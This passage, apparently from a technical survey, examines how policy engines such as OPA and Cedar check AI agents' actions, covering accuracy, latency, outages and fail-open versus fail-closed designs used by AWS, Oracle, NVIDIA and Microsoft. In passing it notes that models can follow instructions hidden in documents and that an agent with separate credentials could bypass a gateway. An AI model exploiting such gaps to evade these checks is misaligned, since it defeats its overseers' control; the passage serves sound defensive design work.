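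The researchers tested AutoCedar on 200 requirements with known reference policies. Using GPT-6-Luna, it produced a policy equivalent to the reference in 178 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. Three runs didn't finish. The other 19 policies satisfied their plans but differed from the reference, and all 19 plans were wrong. In 17 of these cases, the plan required the policy to allow something that the reference denies, so the solver would have rejected the correct policy.

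A model had written the 200 requirements from structured specifications, so they were probably clearer than most organisations' documents. The researchers also used three existing collections of real requirements and derived 316 requests with expected decisions from them. AutoCedar's schemas could express 270 of these requests, and its policies decided 268 correctly. Schemas from direct generation could express 253, and the policies decided 109 correctly. Most of the errors in direct generation came from one collection about a healthcare system.

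#### Mistakes in the approved plan

Solver checks can't find a misreading that the reviewer has already approved. For example, the album's requirements allow "band members" to download tracks. If the schema gave users a general "band member" role, members of any band could download the album. In the researchers' run, the model instead linked each album to its band and each band to its members. Both schemas produce a valid policy that satisfies its plan, so only someone reviewing the schema can tell that the first is wrong.

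AutoCedar catches the problem with Dana's two IDs if the schema defines workers and customers as different types. Cedar's own validator accepts a comparison between a worker and a customer, even though the two can never be equal. AutoCedar rejects the comparison before the reviewer sees the condition. This check doesn't apply if both IDs are plain text fields.

The review also can't restore a requirement that the document leaves out. AutoCedar confirms that every condition it identified has an approved piece of Cedar, but a ban that nobody wrote down never becomes a condition. The researchers haven't yet tested how well people review these plans. The results come from runs without human reviewers, so a person might have caught some of the 19 wrong plans or approved them all.

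### How well people read policies

In a study by Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, people reviewing finished policies often failed to work out what the policies allowed. The study showed 41 graduate students and software engineers AWS policies in their original JSON. One policy contained several narrow rules and a broad one that opened all of an organisation's storage. Only 25 of the 41 listed everything it allowed. The participants then compared two versions of a policy that looked different but allowed the same requests. Only 18 recognised that the new version added no access, and 16 recognised that it removed none.

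Vatsa and colleagues then gave the participants a short summary of what each policy allows. An exact method derives the permitted resources, a language model simplifies the description, and a solver-like tool checks the simplified version against the exact one. With these summaries, all 41 participants listed the full access, 39 correctly answered the first question about changes, and 38 correctly answered the second. They had already seen the same policies once, which may have helped, but practice alone probably doesn't explain such large gains.

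An accurate summary shows what a policy allows, but the reader still has to know what it should allow. A summary of the faulty refund rule might read "support staff can refund any order under 30 days old, up to 200 euros". A careful reader could notice that "any order" includes Dana's own, but someone who had never considered that possibility would probably approve the rule.

A model's own explanation is a weaker aid than a checked summary. In the same study, models described policies consistently but predicted only 59% to 68% of individual decisions correctly, where guessing would have scored 50%. Those models are old, and Qwen3.5-27B's score of 99.1% on the OpenFGA and Cedar requests suggests that newer ones do much better, but a fluent explanation is still poor evidence that a model has understood the rule.

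### Disagreements as a sign of a faulty rule

A model that judges the same requests as the engine can keep testing the rules once they are in use. If the model refuses a refund that the engine allows, one of the two decisions is wrong, and the error may be in the engine's rules.

Suppose the faulty refund rule allows 2,000 refunds in a month, including five that workers issued to themselves. A model given the full policy in plain English refuses four of those five. It also wrongly refuses 2% of the other 1,995, or about 40. The log contains about 44 disagreements, of which four reveal the missing condition. A reviewer who read ten at random would find about one of those four. Grouping the disagreements by shared features would work better, because in all four cases the worker and the customer are the same person.

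When the policy engine blocks an action that the model would allow, the rule may be too strict. Nearly every block by the simulated airline's baggage gate was wrong, so reviewing a few would have exposed the fault quickly. A similar review of refusals uncovered Yu and colleagues' mistaken ban on cabin upgrades.

A model working from the Rego rule, or from a summary of it, will also miss the ban on refunding one's own order. It should instead work from the original policy, ideally along with material that the rule's author didn't use, such as past complaints about refunds. The system also has to run the model on every request, since putting the engine first would leave no disagreements to study.

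The log should record both answers before the system combines them. With a strict veto, the model's refusals block four of the five improper refunds, so the final decisions look nearly right. The shop might then conclude that its rules are sound and remove the model to save money, which would let all five refunds through.

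## Measured delay, outages and the designs used in practice

An organisation that runs a model alongside its policy engine, so that disagreements expose faulty rules, calls the model on every request. In published tests, that call usually takes seconds, while a rule check takes less than a millisecond and so adds almost nothing to the delay. The delay depends mainly on how often the system calls the model and where the engine gets its facts.

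### Timings for models and rule checks

Cheng and colleagues timed the six models they tried in LACE, their smart-home system. Qwen-turbo was the fastest at 1.77 seconds per request and Gemini 2.0 Flash the slowest at 4.42 seconds. DeepSeek-V3, which made the fewest mistakes, took 2.66 seconds. The researchers ran LACE on a computer with 32 GB of memory, far too little for DeepSeek-V3, so that model must have run on a provider's servers. Its time probably includes network delay and any wait in a queue.

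Newer models are not necessarily faster, because many of them write out their reasoning before they answer. Qwen3.5-27B typically wrote 2,733 tokens for each OpenFGA or Cedar request, which would take about 27 seconds at an assumed speed of 100 tokens a second.

LACE groups simultaneous requests into a single prompt. Its decision step takes about 3.3 seconds for one request and 18.8 seconds for ten, or less than two seconds per request. But if LACE acts only once the whole answer has arrived, all ten people wait 18.8 seconds. The decision step took up more than 85% of the total time for ten requests, which leaves at most about 3.3 seconds for finding the relevant rules and running OPA's check on all ten. Finding the rules took about 0.2 seconds, so OPA's checks took at most about 3.1 seconds. OPA could therefore have needed a millisecond per request or a few tenths of a second.

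Other rule checks have tighter figures. *AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) reports timings for a program that checks an agent's file, shell and database commands against written rules on the user's own computer. Over 14 tool calls on macOS, a decision took 0.198 milliseconds on average and 0.745 at most. Thirteen of the 14 decisions were as expected. In the other, the program refused a command to delete a temporary folder when it should have asked the user, because its ban on deleting everything under `/` matched any path that begins with a slash.

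Open Policy Agent's *Policy Performance* gives about 1 millisecond as the time a service might budget for an authorisation decision, not as a measured time. For such cases, OPA can evaluate a restricted part of Rego in nearly constant time, so adding rules hardly slows it down. In the example given, the rule's one variable can take only one value, and OPA only has to check each condition. The shop's refund rule is similar because it looks up a single worker's role.

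A rule that searches a list can take much longer. Capital One's *Optimizing OPA performance* reports 99% faster execution from storing data as objects instead of arrays. If the shop kept its staff in an array, a rule might have to check one entry after another until it found Dana's. With an object keyed by worker ID, `data.roles[input.subject.id]` retrieves her entry directly.

A faster policy engine makes less difference when a decision also involves a model call. In 2024, Cutler and colleagues found Cedar 42.8 to 80.8 times faster than Rego and 28.7 to 35.2 times faster than OpenFGA on three example applications. Cedar's own developers made the comparison, and it covers the engines as they were then. If a Rego decision takes 1 millisecond, switching to Cedar can save at most that millisecond, which nobody would notice after a 2.66-second model call. The saving could matter to a service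 that makes thousands of decisions a second without a model.

A second model takes far longer to review a step than any of these engines. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, trained a small model to review each step an agent proposes and either execute it, refuse it or ask the user. They timed it on one A40 graphics card over 50 test cases with 277 steps in total. The reviewer took 1.57 seconds per step, and the agent, GPT-5.5, took 3.75 seconds. At an average of about 5.5 steps per case, the reviewer adds nearly nine seconds to a task, whereas a 1-millisecond rule check would add less than six milliseconds.

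Llama Guard 3, a content-safety model, took only 0.15 seconds per step on the same card, but it returns just "safe" or "unsafe". Safety Sentry also writes a reason and, where needed, a question for the user. Its decision comes first, so an enforcement point could act before that text is complete. Safety Sentry chose correctly in 91% of the main test but failed to refuse 7% of the steps it should have refused. A rule check that takes a fraction of a millisecond would catch the missed steps that a written rule covers.

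### Delay under each arrangement

Four quantities determine the total delay: the model's time per call (t_m), the engine's time (t_e), the share of requests on which the two disagree (d) and the share that the engine can decide alone (s).

```text
engine checks every verdict:     t_m + t_e
one new prompt per disagreement: (1 + d) × (t_m + t_e)
engine first:                    t_e + (1 − s) × t_m
```

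The table uses DeepSeek-V3's delay of 2.66 seconds and an engine delay of 1 millisecond. It assumes 12% disagreement and that the engine settles 90% of requests.

| Arrangement | Average delay | Individual requests |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 2.66 s | All about 2.66 s |
| Engine checks every verdict | 2.661 s | All about 2.66 s |
| One new prompt per disagreement | 2.98 s | 88% take 2.66 s, 12% take 5.32 s |
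| Engine first | 0.27 s | 90% take 1 ms, 10% take 2.66 s |

The second arrangement makes each decision 0.04% slower than the model alone, so speed is no reason to leave out the check. Asking the model again when it disagrees with the engine adds 12% to the average decision time. The whole increase falls on those requests, which take twice as long.

The 12% is DeepSeek-V3's error rate when LACE gave it the right rules. It is used here because the rate at which OPA disagrees with the model is unpublished. OPA would disagree with exactly 12% of the model's decisions only if it caught every mistake and made none. If OPA often refused requests by default because a condition lacked data, LACE would ask again much more often.

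Running the engine first saves more time when its rules cover more requests. In BACGuard's tests, fixed logic decided every incoming request, but the gates around the bank's model decided only 32.7% of cases. At that share, the average delay would be 1.79 seconds. It could be higher, because the requests left for the model are likely to be the complicated ones, and a model that reasons in writing takes longer on those.

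The acceptable delay depends on the application. Styra's *5 OPA Deployment Performance Models for Microservices* describes a service that shows staff the business details of whoever is calling. It had to respond within 250 milliseconds, because after that the member of staff has already picked up the phone. A rule check fits easily into that time, and Llama Guard's 0.15 seconds might, but every model in LACE would be at least seven times too slow. Dana's refund can tolerate a longer delay, since Jonas won't receive the money for a day or two.

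### The time it takes to fetch facts

The engine takes 1 millisecond to evaluate a request when its facts are in memory. Suppose OPA instead fetches the purchase date from the order database on each request, and the look-up takes 50 milliseconds. If the engine runs first, the average delay rises from 0.27 to 0.32 seconds, and the 90% of requests that took 1 millisecond now take 51.

When the engine runs after the model, some of this time can overlap with the model's running time. OPA needs Dana's role whatever the model decides, so the application can fetch it while the model is running. But if the model has to identify which order Dana means, the application can't look up that order's date until the model has finished.

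Cheng and colleagues suggest storing the answers to common requests, so that repeat requests need neither the model nor the look-up. A stored answer is safe to reuse only while the facts behind it stay the same. For example, an approval stored for order 7731 on day 29 would be wrong on day 30.

### When the model or the engine fails

A veto needs answers from both the model and the engine, so it stops working when either one fails. If the model answers 99.5% of requests in time, the engine answers 99.9%, and their failures are independent, both answer 99.4% of the time. About 60 of every 10,000 requests then lack at least one answer, compared with 50 if the model were used alone.

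If the engine runs first, the model's failures affect only the requests that the rules don't settle. If the rules settle 90%, about 15 of the 10,000 requests go unanswered. An override has the same advantage, as long as the system doesn't wait for the model when the engine already has an answer.

LACE's home case study runs the decision check on a Raspberry Pi or a similar small computer near the devices, and the large model on a provider's servers. If the internet connection fails, the policy engine can still apply a fixed rule that lets the homeowner unlock the front door. A system that also needed the model's approval would lock the homeowner out.

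#### Allowing or blocking when the check is missing

The designer has to decide what happens when the engine crashes or can't be reached. A fail-open system lets the action go ahead, and a fail-closed system blocks it.

In the earlier invented example, one request in five is forbidden and the model wrongly allows 5% of those. The engine in the reliability example fails to answer ten requests in 10,000. Failing closed would block about eight lawful requests, while failing open would produce about 0.1 false approvals, or one per 100,000 requests. On these numbers, failing open seems the better choice unless a false approval does more than about 80 times as much harm as a false denial.

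However, the calculation assumes that the engine fails at random. An attacker who finds a request that crashes the engine, or who can overload it, can choose which requests go unchecked. The attacker would pick one that the model has already accepted, so the 5% no longer applies. This is a strong argument for failing closed on refunds, payments and confidential files.

The airline gates that Reddy and colleagues tested fail open, meaning that they allow actions when they crash. That suits an experiment in which refusing is often the right outcome, because a gate that blocked everything when it crashed could have raised the success rate through a bug. In a real booking system, the same setting would let a programming error leave the database unguarded, and the customer's conversation would look normal.

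The Arkansas data-access controller takes the opposite approach and denies a request when information such as the requester's role or purpose is missing. An employee who wants a sales table can usually wait until someone supplies the missing information, but nobody can recall data that has left the organisation.

Cheng and colleagues discuss a caregiver who needs emergency access to a home camera. They argue that such decisions are rare and important enough to justify a slower answer, which is reasonable when the delay is three seconds. But if the model service is down and LACE fails closed, the caregiver gets no access. A homeowner might prefer a fixed rule that gives named caregivers access to the camera during an outage and notifies the family.

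#### Timeouts and unreadable answers

A timeout limits how long the enforcement point waits before it treats a component as failed. If it is too short, ordinary delays count as failures. A 10-second limit would be generous for a single LACE request but would cut off all ten requests in a batch that takes 18.8 seconds. These failures would happen together at the busiest time, so the earlier assumption that failures are independent is optimistic. The limit also has to allow time for asking the model again, since two calls to DeepSeek-V3 take 5.32 seconds.

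After a timeout, the application can safely send OPA the same query again, because evaluating the refund rule changes nothing. But it can't simply repeat the refund, because Jonas would receive the money twice if the first payment went through and only the confirmation got lost.

An answer that the enforcement point can't parse has the same effect as no answer, and in the earlier structured-output tests some models gave such answers to most requests. An application can also fail open without anyone having decided that it should, like the application described earlier that pays unless it receives `false`.

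### Outdated rules and data

Fail-closed settings help only if the system can tell that something has failed. An engine with old data gives a normal answer.

| Problem | What the enforcement point receives | Does failing closed prevent a false approval? |
|---|---|---|
| The engine has crashed | An error or a timeout | Yes |
| The model is too slow | A timeout | Yes |
| The model's answer is unreadable | No usable verdict | Yes |
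| A fact is missing | A normal answer, which may be "allow" | Only if the rule requires the fact |
| The table of roles is out of date | A normal answer | No |
| The engine has an old version of the rules | A normal answer | No |

Suppose Dana moves from support to the warehouse at 9 am and OPA downloads the table of roles every hour, on the half hour. She can still issue refunds until 9:30. If the downloads stop working on Friday evening and OPA keeps using its last copy, a worker who leaves the support team on Saturday can still issue refunds on Monday. Downloading the table more often shortens the normal delay but doesn't help when downloads fail.

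The shop can make the rule depend on the age of the data. If the staff system adds the export time to each table, this condition holds for two hours:

```rego
roles_fresh if time.now_ns() - data.roles_exported_at_ns < 7200000000000
```

Adding `roles_fresh` to the refund rule turns a failed download into a denial, but a two-hour fault in the staff system then stops every refund. A longer freshness limit for small refunds might be a sensible compromise.

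Faulty rules are easier to handle, because the system can reject them before any request arrives. In OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for running agents, a policy that gives an agent write access to `/`, the whole file system, fails validation, and OpenShell refuses to create or update it. If a policy file loaded from disk fails validation, the sandbox falls back to a restrictive default. AWS runs its checks when an administrator attaches rules to the gateway between agents and their tools. If the checks find a logical error, the attachment fails and the administrator receives a description of the error.

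Rules about earlier actions also depend on a record of events. AWS has a language for such rules, Dogwood, but intends its reference interpreter for testing, not production. InfoQ's list of what a production system would have to add includes trusted timestamps, authenticated events and durable storage. If that storage loses an hour of events, a rule that caps refunds will miss any made in that hour, and a rule that requires earlier approval will block actions that were approved during it.

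### Where builders put the check

Microsoft's design record, AWS's explanation of why it chose Cedar and Oracle's account of its prototype each give the reasoning behind a design for controlling agents. None of them contains counts of blocked actions, wrong blocks or outages, so they are evidence of what engineers prefer and why, but not of how well the designs work in use.

AWS treats the model as untrusted, because a model can invent a harmful action or follow instructions hidden in a document. The model can't carry out an action, such as issuing a refund, by itself. Other software has to call a tool for it, and AWS places the check at that point, outside the agent's code. The check covers only calls that pass through AWS's gateway, so an agent with a separate password for the order database could bypass it.

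AWS considered two alternatives. The first is for engineers to fix the agent's steps in advance. This makes the agent an ordinary program with a chat interface, and a model's output can still cause harm at any step that uses it. The second is for a person to approve each action. AWS keeps this for critical operations but expects people who approve everything to stop paying attention. Human approval also takes much longer than any of the model calls described here.

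A single gateway rule can use both trusted and untrusted facts. In AWS's example of a bulk discount, the customer's tier comes from a login token, while the quantity comes from the model's tool call.

The gateway also hides from the model any tools that the rules would always deny. This prevents some attempts that the engine would otherwise block. It may also save time, since every blocked attempt uses up a step, and GPT-5.5 took 3.75 seconds per step in Safety Sentry's test.

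#### Two checks in Oracle's prototype

Oracle's prototype Intent Authorization Engine runs two checks before an agent acts. The first compares the action with the user's task, and the second uses OPA to apply company policy. Suppose a user who may read and delete files asks for this month's sales report. If the agent tries to delete the report, the first check blocks it because the user didn't ask for a deletion. If the agent tries to open another team's private report, the first check might allow it because the user asked to read a report, but OPA denies it.

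The two checks fill a gap in Sapien, which enforces the user's request but leaves other rules to decide whether the user is entitled to make it. Oracle locks the request at the start so the agent can't widen it later, and gives it a time limit. But Oracle's account doesn't explain how "Show me this month's sales report" becomes a precise boundary on what the agent may do. If a model draws that boundary and misreads the request, the error affects every later comparison with the task, although OPA can still block what company policy forbids.

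Oracle wants each check to limit the damage when the other is wrong. But both rely on the same identity service, and Oracle acknowledges that a mistake there weakens everything after it. The chain is also longer than in a simple veto, because a request needs the identity service, both checks and the storage service. If each of these four works 99.9% of the time, failures are independent, and any failure blocks the request, about 40 requests in 10,000 will fail. Oracle gives no timings for the prototype.

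#### Why NVIDIA chose Cedar

Oracle uses OPA, and Microsoft's toolkit supports both Rego and Cedar. NVIDIA announced in November 2026 that it was adopting Cedar for OpenShell, whose earlier policies were written in YAML, a plain-text format for settings. Raman's three main reasons are that Cedar allows exact comparison of policies, offers a path to temporal rules and is an open industry standard. Speed is not one of them, although Cedar was much faster than Rego in the 2024 tests. A fraction of a millisecond per action hardly matters in a sandbox where an agent works for minutes or hours.

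Exact comparison is useful when someone changes an agent's permissions. In an AWS example, a rule permits bulk discounts except on limited-edition products. A developer narrows the exception to orders of more than 200 items. The edit adds a condition, so it looks stricter, but an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount. Cedar's analysis reports that the new rule is more permissive, which a reviewer approving dozens of such edits could easily miss.

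#### Models inside and outside the decision

Microsoft's *ADR 0004* (2026), a design record for its agent-control toolkit, goes furthest in excluding models, forbidding any language model in the step that allows or denies an action. Microsoft wants decisions that it can test and audit, and that don't depend on a prompt or the availability of an outside model service. The record gives the delay from model-based guards as tens to hundreds of milliseconds, compared with less than one millisecond for its rules. Llama Guard's 150 milliseconds fall within that range, but Safety Sentry took about ten times as long.

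Microsoft acknowledges that this leaves no room to interpret loosely worded text, such as the parent's rule about emergencies, during the decision. Microsoft moves that judgement to when people draft the rules or review the results of shadow mode, in which the system records the decisions the rules would produce but does not enforce them.

A shop that uses a model only to find faulty rules can use the same separation. OPA decides each refund immediately, and the model checks the log overnight and flags decisions that differ from its own. Customers don't wait for the model, and if the model service is down, the review is late but refunds continue. But the model can't stop a bad refund before the money is sent.

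AWS now lets a Cedar rule set a threshold on the confidence scores from its content checks, according to Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*. The gateway requests the score, compares it with the threshold and allows or denies the call. Cedar always makes the same decision for the same score, but the score is an estimate rather than a recorded fact. The gateway also has to wait for the scoring service, and whoever writes the rule has to decide whether a call may go ahead when no score arrives.
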